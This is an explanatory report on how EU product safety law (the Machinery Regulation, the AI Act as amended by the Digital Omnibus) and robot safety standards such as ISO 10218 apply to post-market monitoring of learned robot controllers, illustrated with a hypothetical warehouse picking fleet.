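# Post-market monitoring duties for learned robot controllers under product safety law

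## Learned robot controllers and the duties that follow a sale

A learned robot controller is a neural network that turns camera images, other sensor readings and often a written or spoken instruction into robot motion. Engineers train it on recorded examples instead of programming each movement. Warehouses and factories have begun to use robots with these controllers in daily work. Even after the sale, product safety law requires the companies that make them to keep records, monitor how the robots behave in use, report serious events and correct faults. The difficulty of meeting these duties depends a good deal on how the controller works.

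### Programmed and learned control

Most industrial robots still run on scripts. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) classifies the large majority of deployed industrial robots as scripted or remotely operated. Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics, *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application*, 2026). Usually, an engineer "teaches" the arm a fixed sequence of positions and simple actions, such as closing the gripper, and the arm replays it with little feedback from its sensors (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, 2026). When a scripted arm strikes a shelf, an engineer can open the program, find the position that caused the collision and change it.

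A learned controller has no such line to change. One type is the vision-language-action model (VLA). *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures in these models, describes how they work. At each step the model receives colour images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's current state, and it outputs a "chunk" of actions for the next H time steps. The robot carries out the first few, and then the model computes a new chunk from new images. In tests of a controller from the German company Sereact, reported in *Cortex 2.0* (Aida, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a chunk held 12 actions at 30 per second, or 0.4 seconds of motion. Everything that determines those actions lies in the network's billions of weights.

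The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), lets authorities request a machine's source code or programming logic when they need it to check compliance. It defines source code as software in a programming language, "unambiguous and understandable to humans". Unlike a script of positions, a file of weights does not fit that definition well. An authority that obtained the weights would still have to test the robot or study its logs to learn how it moves.

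Errors also depend on the scene. Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* how they adapted a pretrained VLA at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a package so that the lid closes flat. In the two hardest trials, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product in 65% of the failed attempts, and the arm carried several bags at once in 23%. Small parts lay hidden under the instruction manual, the edges of transparent bags ran together in the images, and the wrist camera often had a poor view. These failures differ from ordinary bugs because the same weights might handle the next bag correctly. The final success rate fell short of the team's expectations. Aida and colleagues report much higher success rates for other controllers,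 95% to 98% on four tasks, but they too describe warehouses where the mix of objects changes quickly between sites and even between work shifts.

The Siemens team collected demonstrations in three rounds, including extra examples of recovery from mistakes. After each round, it fine-tuned the original pretrained model on all the demonstrations collected so far, which in effect produced a new controller. Training adjusts weights that many motions share, so a round meant to address dropped bags can also change how the arm moves when it hasn't dropped one.

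### The usual arrangement: a learned layer and a safety layer

Nobody can tell from a learned controller's weights what it will do in every scene, so builders usually do not rely on it to keep people safe. The controller performs the task, while separate safety-rated equipment limits the robot's speed and range, or stops it, whatever the controller commands. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, from the manual for a widely used make of arm, gives typical examples. Each joint has a position limit and a speed limit, and the arm slows or stops before a motion would exceed the position limit, whether the command came from a script or a neural network.

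Engineers grade a "safety-rated" function by how reliably it works, including when a component fails, on scales called performance level (PL) and safety integrity level (SIL). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, specifies PL d and SIL 2 for Class II robots and the lower PL b or SIL 1 for Class I. No comparable grade exists for how well a vision-language-action (VLA) model picks objects.

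Google DeepMind (2026) recommends this kind of layering in the documentation for its Gemini Robotics On-Device model, with low-level controllers for collision-free motion and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, describes a similar commercial deployment of a VLA in the warehouse of the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron. The robot company Nomagic used the model for cases in which its robots got stuck and needed a person, and roughly halved the rate of such interventions. The VLA does not reach 99.9% success by itself, so Nomagic's older conventional software catches errors and enforces safety.

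The safety layer covers only the hazards its designers specified. A scanner that stops the arm when somebody comes close does not detect what the gripper is holding. In 2018 a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured an aerosol can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an opinion piece in the workplace-safety magazine EHS Today, says the robot was operating as designed and the safety system had never accounted for its cargo. A manufacturer that monitored only the stopping function would miss this kind of harm.

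### Before the sale and after it

European law imposes duties to keep a machine safe both before and after it is sold. Before the sale, the maker assesses the product itself in many cases, and an outside body does so in some. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the maker must design the machine to meet a list of essential health and safety requirements, write the technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and affix the CE mark. These steps apply to a particular design and rely on the evidence available at the time.

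The maker must keep checking its machines for problems after they are sold. Where the risks make it appropriate, it must test samples of machines already on the market, investigate the results and, if necessary, keep a register of complaints, faulty machines and recalls. A maker with reason to believe that a machine does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must immediately tell the national authorities if the machine presents a risk. The terms "appropriate" and "if necessary" leave a lot to the maker's judgement. The EU's AI Act adds a more systematic duty, called post-market monitoring, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Whether a given robot is high-risk under the Act is a separate legal question.

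Public authorities carry out market surveillance. They can demand documents, check products and order a fix, a withdrawal (which keeps machines still in the supply chain from reaching buyers) or a recall (which brings back machines that users already have). But they do not continuously monitor robots in use, so much of what they learn about them has to come from the companies that make and operate them.

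### Who owes the duties and who holds the data

The maker, or "manufacturer", can be a firm that has a machine built and sells it under its own name, or a firm that builds a machine and puts it into service for its own use. A retailer that assembles picking robots for its own warehouse is therefore a manufacturer.

An integrator buys an arm, a mobile base, a gripper and perhaps a trained model, and combines them into a robot for a particular job. The Machinery Regulation has no separate category for integrators. An arm that cannot yet perform a specific application is "partly completed machinery". An integrator who turns that arm into a picking robot and sells it under its own name becomes the manufacturer of the whole robot, while the arm's maker keeps a narrower set of duties for the arm.

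The importer is the EU-based firm that first places a robot from outside the EU on the EU market. It must check that the maker has done the assessment and paperwork, and it must itself correct faults and notify authorities.

Finally, a robot used at work, unlike a consumer product, involves an employer, such as the warehouse operator whose staff work beside it. An employer who only uses the machine is not one of the "economic operators" that have product duties under the regulation, though member states may set rules to protect workers who install or use machinery. In the United States, a standard for mobile industrial robots, R15.08 Part 2, requires organisations that deploy warehouse robots to assess the risks of each site before installation, according to EHS Today.

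The maker, integrator, importer and employer each hold different information about a robot, and the split does not match their legal duties. The maker often has the most operating data. Sereact has accumulated over 500 million manipulation interactions from its warehouse fleet, recording images, joint states, forces, vacuum pressure and contact signals 30 times a second, and Aida and colleagues trained on a selection of 10 million. The integrator knows the site's layout and where the scanner's stopping zones lie. An importer may have little beyond documents and complaints. The employer knows who was hurt and may have the injury in its accident book, but the images that would explain it may be on the maker's server, and nobody may connect the two records unless a contract or a rule brings them together. A provider that still owns and maintains the robot can get its logs more easily. The International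 Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that robots-as-a-service, in which customers pay to use the robot instead of buying it, is already the dominant business model in the US.

### An example fleet

An imaginary fleet of 200 mobile picking robots makes these duties easier to test. Each robot is an arm on a wheeled base that drives along warehouse aisles and takes items from shelves. Close real counterparts include Locus Array and the Autopicker, which the robot company Brightpick sells. The Robot Report describes Locus Array as a mobile picking system whose maker runs foundation models (large pretrained networks) on local NVIDIA hardware.

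Each robot in the example works 4,000 hours a year, about two eight-hour shifts on 250 days, and attempts 30 task runs an hour:

- 200 robots × 4,000 hours = 800,000 robot-hours a year
- 800,000 hours × 30 runs = 24 million runs a year

At a success rate of 99.9%, which Rivière and Denain give as the optimistic end of what roboticists report for warehouse picking, the fleet would still fail 24,000 times a year. Nearly all of these would be task failures, such as a dropped box or a missed grasp. A harmful event, one that injures a person or damages property, can happen even when the task succeeds, since an arm can bruise a worker's hand and still deliver the item. If the fleet injured one person a year, that would be one injury in 24 million runs. Tests before the sale provide little evidence about events so rare. Kim and colleagues ran their robot on a live production line for 5 hours and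 10 minutes, a long trial by the standards of the field. With every robot running, the example fleet would match those hours in about 93 seconds.

The fleet comes in four versions:

- (A) A frozen policy, meaning a learned controller whose weights no longer change, moves the arm, and a certified scanner stops it when a person comes near.
- (B) A learned person detector triggers the stop.
- (C) The maker retrains the policy every month on data from the fleet.
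- (D) The maker sells a home version to consumers.

Version A is the conventional arrangement. The case for the scanner does not depend on the policy's weights, so the maker can focus its monitoring on harms the scanner does not cover, such as the one involving the aerosol can.

In version B, the safety layer includes a neural network. Kim and colleagues built such a system for their unfenced production line. A network estimates from laser measurements which parts of the workspace are occupied. If it finds more than 0.1% of the inner zone occupied, the robot stops; if only the outer zone exceeds that threshold, the robot slows to 70% of normal speed. They chose this design because push-buttons and simple stop-and-go rules kept interrupting the work, and they call the result a research prototype, not a certified safety system. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* similarly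 describes models designed to stop when people enter their working area, but adds that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Sources disagree on whether version B is a good idea. NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest because it launched a robot safety platform in 2026, argues that traditional safety methods fail once robots work outside safety cages and that AI-driven safety is the solution. The EHS Today article disagrees, arguing that a stopping function must follow defined, verifiable logic. Workshop slides hosted at MIT, *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026), list specific ways a stop can go wrong on an AI-based mobile robot: no stop command because the scene is unlike the training data, a command 150 milliseconds late because the fleet's computing is overloaded, or a restart with a person still 0.8 metres away because the model's confidence has recovered.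 The first is the worst for monitoring, because a detector that misses a person may log an empty aisle, which looks like normal operation.

In Version C, data from the robots is used to change the product. Brightpick's *Why mobile manipulators are taking over warehouses* describes using successful picks, failed attempts and human interventions to improve the whole fleet. In 2026 a software update let its robots finish a pick while already driving to the next one, which raised productivity by up to 15%. The hardware stayed the same, but people in the aisle now encountered an arm that worked while the base was moving. With monthly retraining, the example fleet would use 12 controllers a year, each completing about 2 million runs before it was replaced. It would then be hard to determine how much of January's safety record still applied in June.

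Version D is the furthest from current practice. Rivière and Denain find that laundry folding and tidying are the household tasks closest to deployment, and that robots remain unreliable or largely untested at the other tasks they examined. Homes also change constantly. A home robot would be unlikely to run 4,000 hours a year, so the fleet calculation gives only an upper bound. The robot would work around children and pets, with no safety officer to write down near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Its camera would also record the inside of people's homes.

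For each version, the questions are what someone must record, detect and report once the robots are in use, and whether current logging and failure-detection techniques make this possible.

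## Which European rules bind a given controller

Two European laws can impose duties on the maker of a learned controller after the sale: the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. A maker can work out which of them applies by answering three questions in order:

1. Is the robot machinery?
2. Does a learned part of it ensure a safety function? If so, an independent body may have to assess that part before the sale.
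3. Is the learned part a high-risk AI system under Article 6(1) of the AI Act?

The order matters because the AI Act's test depends on whether another product law already calls for an outside assessment.

### Is the robot machinery?

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, machinery is usually an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a motor or other drive and joined for a specific application. A mobile picking robot easily meets this definition. A robot that arrives without its application software also meets it, because the definition includes an assembly that lacks only that upload. A maker therefore cannot avoid the regulation by shipping the hardware first and the learned controller later as a download.

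The regulation excludes machines specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. That takes out many prototypes, though probably not a trial on a working production line. For home robots, the relevant exclusion is the one for household appliances intended for domestic use. It applies only if the appliance falls under the Low Voltage Directive, which covers electrical equipment within certain voltage limits, or the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers products that use radio, including Wi-Fi. Recital 18 of the Machinery Regulation gives the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but impose no duties.)

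The regulation does not define "household appliance". A robot that folds laundry looks like one, but a general-purpose humanoid that carries shopping, tidies and mows the lawn is harder to classify.

### Which learned parts need an outside assessment

The makers of most machinery assess it themselves, through a procedure called module A. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions. For the categories in Part A, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state to assess products) must always take part. For those in Part B, the maker may assess the product without a notified body only if it follows harmonised standards that are specific to the category and cover every relevant requirement.

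Part A has two entries on machine learning. Point 5 covers separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring ...". Point 6 covers machinery with such a system built in, and it limits the outside assessment to that system, so the maker can still assess the rest of the robot.

Both entries require a safety function, which the regulation defines as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The picking policy in version A of the example fleet has no such function, because it fetches items while the scanner protects people. Version A therefore falls outside Part A even if its policy counts as self-evolving. The scanner falls under Part B as a device for detecting people, but its manufacturer is responsible for that.

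In version B, the learned person detector triggers the stop, so it ensures a safety function. If the robot maker buys the detector from a supplier that has already had it assessed by a notified body, the maker does not need a second certification just for building it in, according to recital 54 of the Machinery Regulation.

Some policies are harder to classify, such as the Google DeepMind models that are meant to stop when people come close. Such a policy ensures a safety function if the maker relies on the stop in its risk assessment, but probably does not if a certified scanner already covers the hazard and the maker treats the stop as an extra. Makers can influence the classification by choosing what to rely on, and an authority would check the risk assessment to see what they chose.

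### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Almost every learned safety system on sale today has fixed weights, so whether a notified body must be involved for version B depends on what the phrase means.

On the narrow reading, only a system that continues to learn in use is self-evolving. This is the more natural sense of the words, since a frozen detector always gives the same output for the same image. The phrase in Annex I also includes "using machine learning approaches". If training before the sale were enough, every machine-learning system would be self-evolving and the term would add nothing. Elsewhere, the Machinery Regulation refers to a machine's "learning phase" and requires makers to assess hazards from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests changes after the sale. Recital 55 also excludes from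 the rules on third-party assessment software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions.

The broad reading also covers frozen models. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that coverage under the regulation depends on a system's capability and not on when the learning happened, so a model that a maker trained and then froze still qualifies. Intertek sells such assessments and cites no official ruling in support. Recital 54 of the Machinery Regulation is better evidence. It justifies the outside assessment by the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of these systems, and a frozen neural network is as dependent on data and as opaque as one that keeps learning. Recital 55 is less clear than it first looks, since nobody programmed the rule a trained detector uses to tell a person from a pallet. The narrow reading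 would also allow a maker to retrain a detector on its own servers every month, ship each new version frozen, and never involve a notified body.

The wording favours the narrow reading, but the stated purpose favours the broad one, and EU courts give purpose considerable weight. A maker of version B would therefore be unwise to rely on the narrow reading. If the maker assesses the detector alone and a court later takes the broad view, every robot in the fleet will lack a compulsory assessment. Using a notified body avoids that risk, though the maker will have lost time and money if a court takes the narrow view. Strictly, the regulation prescribes self-assessment for machinery outside Annex I, but an authority is unlikely to object to an extra check.

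Official guidance has not settled the matter. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, which will focus mainly on cyber-safety and AI, according to the minutes of the Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by an Austrian-German software firm, reports that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering protection against corruption, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not fully approved its draft on AI safety functions. The finished guide will not be binding, since officials explained at the Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) that binding interpretation is for the Court of Justice. At the same meeting, a representative of the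 European standards bodies remarked that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems, which may help explain the slow progress.

The dispute also affects version A. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which holds the essential health and safety requirements, has special rules for control systems with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Both rules apply whether or not the learned part ensures a safety function. On the broad reading, a frozen picking policy therefore does not need the outside assessment but still has to meet these design rules.

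### When a controller is high-risk under the AI Act

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions, and a controller is high-risk only if it meets both. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in the Act's own Annex I, or be such a product itself. And that law must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. (The Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, which would matter if, say, an employer used the robot's cameras to rate workers' performance.)

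Both laws use the term "safety component", but they define it differently. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that only the AI Act's definition applies under Article 6(1).

| | Machinery Regulation, Article 3(3) | AI Act, Article 3(14) |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Designed or intended to fulfil a safety function, and its failure endangers people | Fulfils a safety function, or its failure endangers people or property |
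| How it reaches the market | Separately from the machine | Makes no difference |
| Is it needed for the machine to work? | No, or an ordinary part could replace it | Makes no difference |
| Picking policy built into the robot | No | Possibly, because of the danger if it fails |
| Learned person detector built into the robot | No, though point 6 of Annex I may cover it | Yes |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Under Article 3(14), a component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce harm to people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience, quality control and similar functions. On its own, this would exempt nearly every picking policy, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system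 whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. Article 6(1b) does not mention property, so a controller that could at worst crush a carton probably remains excluded.

Version A's policy could well be a safety component in the AI Act's sense, because its failure could endanger people. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of an AI system that aims a crop sprayer. Its purpose is to save chemicals, but it may count as a safety component because it could spray somebody standing nearby. A robot arm that swings goods over an aisle is not very different. The draft requires a real danger in the context of the product, more than a theoretical possibility, so the maker of version A can reply that the scanner stops the arm whatever the policy commands. That reply addresses collisions with people the scanner can see, but not the danger of the gripper puncturing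 an aerosol can.

Version A's controller would still not be high-risk. Its robot is not listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, so the maker carries out the assessment alone and the third-party condition is not met. A controller can be dangerous enough to count as a safety component and still have no high-risk duties, because no product law requires a third party to assess the machine. The European Commission presents this as intended, since the AI Act builds on the risk classes of existing product laws without changing them.

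Under the European Commission's draft interpretation, the third-party condition also covers products in Part B of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, because makers may assess those products themselves only if they apply harmonised standards. A frozen person detector sold as a separate device belongs at least to Part B, as a device for detecting people, so it would be high-risk even on the narrow reading of "self-evolving". If a robot's maker built the same detector into the robot, it would fall under neither part on the narrow reading. There is no obvious safety reason for this difference, which is a further argument for the broad reading.

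It is also uncertain whether the picking policy in version B is high-risk. If a notified body has to assess the robot's person detector, the robot arguably becomes a product that requires third-party assessment. Any other safety component in it, including the picking policy, might then be high-risk as well. However, point 6 limits the assessment to the learned system that ensures the safety function. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) do not address this case and are non-binding, according to their chapter on general principles.

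### The home robot and the four versions compared

Version D, the home robot, probably falls outside the Machinery Regulation. If it counts as a household appliance and has Wi-Fi, the Radio Equipment Directive applies instead. That directive is still one of the laws for which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly, so at first sight the AI Act applies to the home robot in full.

The AI Act's post-market monitoring duty applies to a robot controller only if the controller is high-risk. The European Commission expects most AI in smart appliances, such as thermostats and washing machines, to fall outside the definition of a safety component. It makes an exception where a failure could endanger people, especially children and vulnerable users, and gives door locks and child-lock functions as examples. A robot arm moving near a toddler is much closer to these examples than to a thermostat.

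But the third-party condition is not met because, as the European Commission notes, the directive allows a maker to assess the safety of radio equipment without an outside body, even if it doesn't use harmonised standards. The directive can require a notified body for other matters, such as use of the radio spectrum. However, under Article 6(1c), which the Omnibus added, an outside assessment required solely for risks unrelated to health and safety does not count. A home robot with no radio would fall under the Low Voltage Directive, which is not in the AI Act's Annex I.

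The maker of the home robot has no AI Act duty to run a post-market monitoring system or report serious incidents, even though the robot works around children with no safety officer nearby. The maker of a warehouse robot with a learned person detector may face equivalent duties from 2028. General consumer safety law still applies to the home robot. If an authority decided that the home robot was not a household appliance, it would be machinery, and the same rules would apply as for version A or B.

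| Version | Main product law | Must an outside body assess the learned part? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: frozen policy, certified scanner | Machinery Regulation | No | No |
| B: learned person detector, built in | Machinery Regulation | Yes on the broad reading, no on the narrow one | Yes on the broad reading, no on the narrow one |
| C: monthly retraining of the policy | Machinery Regulation | No | No |
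| D: home robot with Wi-Fi | Radio Equipment Directive, if a household appliance | No, as regards safety | No |

Part A does not cover version C, even though its behaviour changes twelve times a year, because the picking policy ensures no safety function. A maker that also retrains the person detector is in the same position as the maker of version B, but has a weaker argument that the detector does not evolve. Under recital 32 of the Machinery Regulation, the original risk assessment should still address software updates to the picking policy that the maker foresees at the time of sale, which clearly include planned monthly retraining.

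### What the Omnibus changed for machinery

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products under Section A laws, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B laws, almost none of the Act applies, and the legislator is supposed to write equivalent duties into the product law. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B.

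Under Article 2(2), only a few AI Act provisions apply to high-risk AI in machinery. These are Article 6(1), which classifies the system, a new Article 60a on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and set transitional rules. Rules on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision, will apply only once the product law has incorporated the AI Act's requirements. The Act's fines no longer apply, because Article 99, which sets them, is not among the listed provisions. Member states will punish breaches with the penalties they set for the Machinery Regulation.

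To replace the lost duties, the Omnibus obliges the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The new requirements must reflect:

- Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which covers risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness
- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on keeping automatically generated logs
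- Article 72, on post-market monitoring
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents

The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act's, and the delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They would not cover Version A, because they concern only AI systems that Article 6(1) classifies as high-risk.

Much of this list fits awkwardly into Annex III. The Machinery Regulation defines the essential requirements as provisions on the "design and construction" of products, and a machine must meet them when it goes on the market. Logging fits well enough, since an engineer can build a robot that records its decisions. But reviewing fleet data every month and reporting accidents on time are duties on the robot's maker, and they begin after the annex normally applies.

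The annex already places some duties on companies. Its general principles require the maker to carry out a risk assessment, which is a process rather than a feature of the machine. The Commission could likewise require a monitoring plan in the technical documentation, so that a notified body could examine it before the sale. It would be harder to use product conformity rules to make the maker follow the plan afterwards. A company might also object that a new reporting duty goes beyond the "non-essential elements" of a law that a delegated act may change. The Commission would have a good answer, since Parliament and the Council named Articles 72 and 73 in the mandate.

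The mandate omits Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. Among other things, they must monitor the system, tell the provider about serious incidents, keep the logs under their control, and inform workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace. The omission is consistent with the Machinery Regulation, which does not impose its product duties on employers as users. But without Article 26, nothing in the new scheme requires a warehouse operator to tell the robot's maker that somebody was hurt, so that duty would have to come from national rules or a contract.

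The mandate also leaves out Article 25, which requires the supplier of an AI model and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on information and technical access. A robot company that buys a VLA from another firm will have to negotiate for these without that legal requirement. The mandate omits Article 20 as well, but this matters less because the Machinery Regulation has its own rule on corrective action.

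### The argument over the move

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the trade association for Europe's digital industry, welcomed the change as the end of "double conformity assessment". It estimated that the change would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year, a figure it based on a 2025 report on AI standards from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. About 98% of machinery companies are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's recitals.

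The term "double conformity assessment" overstates the problem. The European Commission explains that the AI Act relied on the assessment procedures of the product laws and let makers build its requirements into their existing risk and quality management. The overlap lay mainly in the requirements, because makers would have had two sets of rules on risk management, records and cybersecurity, with two definitions of a safety component. The procedure was also unclear. When Ireland asked at the April 2025 expert meeting whether a machine would need two different notified bodies, the Commission could not give a definite answer.

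Critics can point to the uncertainty that replaced the overlap. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, accepts that the legislator aimed to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but concludes that the real effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

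For workers, the most concrete objection is the loss of Article 26, which removes a direct duty to inform them and their representatives. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, whereas the delegated acts are to add only "health and safety requirements". The new annex could deal with a person detector that works less well for people with darker skin, because that would still be a safety problem, but a robot whose cameras build up a detailed record of each worker's movements may not pose a safety problem.

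How much this reduces safety depends on delegated acts that the Commission has until 2028 to finish. If they carry over Articles 72 and 73 in substance, makers of high-risk machinery will have much the same monitoring duties as before, under one law instead of two. The duties on users and model suppliers would still be missing, and the Commission has no clear power under its present mandate to restore them.

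### When the rules apply

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force and machinery moves to Section B |
| End of 2026 | The Commission plans to adopt its final guidelines on high-risk classification |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72, with a voluntary template |
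| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in Section A products, and the delegated acts for machinery must apply by this date |

The date for the final guidelines comes from Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, and could slip. The other dates are in the legislation.

The January 2027 date applies to each machine separately. If the maker of the example fleet sells 100 robots in December 2026 and 100 identical ones in February 2027, the first batch has to meet the old directive and the second has to meet the new regulation. Authorities can already use the Machinery Regulation's procedures for dangerous products on both. Type-examination certificates issued under the directive stay valid until they expire, but they do not cover the new requirements. The European Commission told its expert group that a maker can obtain a supplementary certificate for those requirements, limited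 to AI safety, cyber-safety or both.

The AI Act is more lenient toward older products. Under the Omnibus, if one unit of a high-risk system is lawfully on the market before the duties begin, later units of the same model are exempt until the design changes significantly. Whether machinery will get a similar exemption depends on the delegated acts. For a fleet retrained monthly, any such exemption would also depend on what counts as a significant change.

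For just over 18 months, between January 2027 and August 2028, the Machinery Regulation applies but the new AI requirements may not. During that time, a maker of version B would need a notified body on the broad reading, but would have only the regulation's general monitoring duties. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for a law firm, advise makers to base their risk assessments on the current state of science and technology until harmonised standards arrive, partly to limit their liability.

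The Commission would have to notify Parliament and the Council of the delegated acts by about the start of April 2028 to leave time for the full objection period, which is two months and can be extended by two more. Industrial robots can take years to develop, so a company now designing one for sale in late 2028 cannot wait for the final text. Its best guide is the AI Act. Until machinery has its own AI standards, the Omnibus lets makers use those written for the AI Act to show that they meet the new requirements.

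## What ISO 10218, UL 3300 and related standards require

European machinery law sets goals, such as keeping a robot within its movement space, and mostly lets engineers decide how to meet them. Many of their methods come from standards, which are technical documents negotiated by committees of manufacturers, users and safety bodies. The robot standards cover design and installation at length, but they contain much less about the years after installation and almost nothing about learned controllers.

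### Which standard covers which robot

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO, 2025), is for the company that builds the arm. Part 2, published in Britain under the same title (BSI, 2025), is for the integrator who turns the arm into a working installation. In September 2025, the American automation trade association A3 announced that the United States had adopted both parts as R15.06 (A3, 2025). A3 then added a third part for companies that use the robots. That part was approved on 7 October 2025, according to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026).

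| Standard | Edition | Robots in scope |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Third, February 2025 | Industrial arms as the manufacturer delivers them |
| ISO 10218-2 | Second, February 2025 | Arms integrated for a task in an industrial workplace |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06 | 2025, three parts | As ISO 10218, plus requirements for users |
| UL 3300 | 2024 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots |
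| ISO 13482 | 2014, under revision in 2025 | Personal care robots |

None of these standards fully covers the example fleet of mobile picking robots. Part 2 excludes several hazards, including the mobility of an arm mounted on a mobile platform, so the maker can use it for the arm but needs another standard for the driving. In the US, that is the R15.08 series on industrial mobile robots. ISO has a separate standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4. ANSI, which approves American national standards, sells it in a package with R15.06 and R15.08.

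Part 2 also excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids. A pressurised can of bear repellent is arguably one. If so, an integrator at the New Jersey warehouse could have complied fully with Part 2 without considering what would happen if the gripper punctured the can.

### Stops, distances and contact

ISO 10218 distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a scanner triggers. A protective stop need not cut the power. In what the 2025 edition calls a monitored standstill, the motors stay on while a safety function checks that the arm is not moving. Universal Robots offers this on its arms and lets the customer choose between an automatic and a manual restart. According to the technical manual that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, publishes for its inspectors, an automatic restart is acceptable only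 if the system can verify that nobody is still in the protected space. A learned person detector would break this condition if its confidence recovered while someone was still there.

When people and robots share a space, the integrator has two main options. The first is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops before anyone gets within reach. Annex L of Part 2 covers the minimum distance and is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it. A simplified version of the calculation comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification whose content ISO has mostly merged into ISO 10218:

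S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

- S is the minimum distance between person and robot.
- v_h is the person's speed, normally taken as 1.6 metres a second.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T_r is the reaction time, from detection to the start of braking.
- T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop.
- B is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is how far a body part can reach into the zone before the sensor picks it up.
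- Z allows for errors in the measured positions of person and robot.

Suppose a picking robot's base is standing still while its arm moves at 1 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds, covering 0.15 metres. With 0.2 metres for C and 0.1 metres for Z:

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.19 metres

One of the faults in the MIT workshop slides is an overloaded computer that sends commands late. If the stop command is 150 milliseconds late, the person walks another 0.24 metres in that time and the arm travels another 0.15 metres, so the minimum distance rises to 1.58 metres. A robot that still begins stopping at 1.19 metres no longer has an adequate margin.

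This part of the standard is well suited to monitoring. A maker can record the reaction time and braking distance at every stop to catch worn brakes or a slow computer before they hurt anyone. But the formula has no term for a person the sensor never detects. Missed detections are the bigger worry with a learned detector, and timing data from successful stops will not reveal them.

The second option is power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch people but not hard enough to injure them. According to OSHA's manual, the integrator works out where the robot could touch a worker and whether the body part could move away (transient contact) or would be trapped against something (quasi-static contact). Then someone measures the force and pressure of each contact and compares them with limits for that part of the body. The robot must not touch sensitive regions such as the face and throat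 at all. In the 2025 edition, the limits are in Part 2's Annex M, which is informative, meaning it gives guidance.

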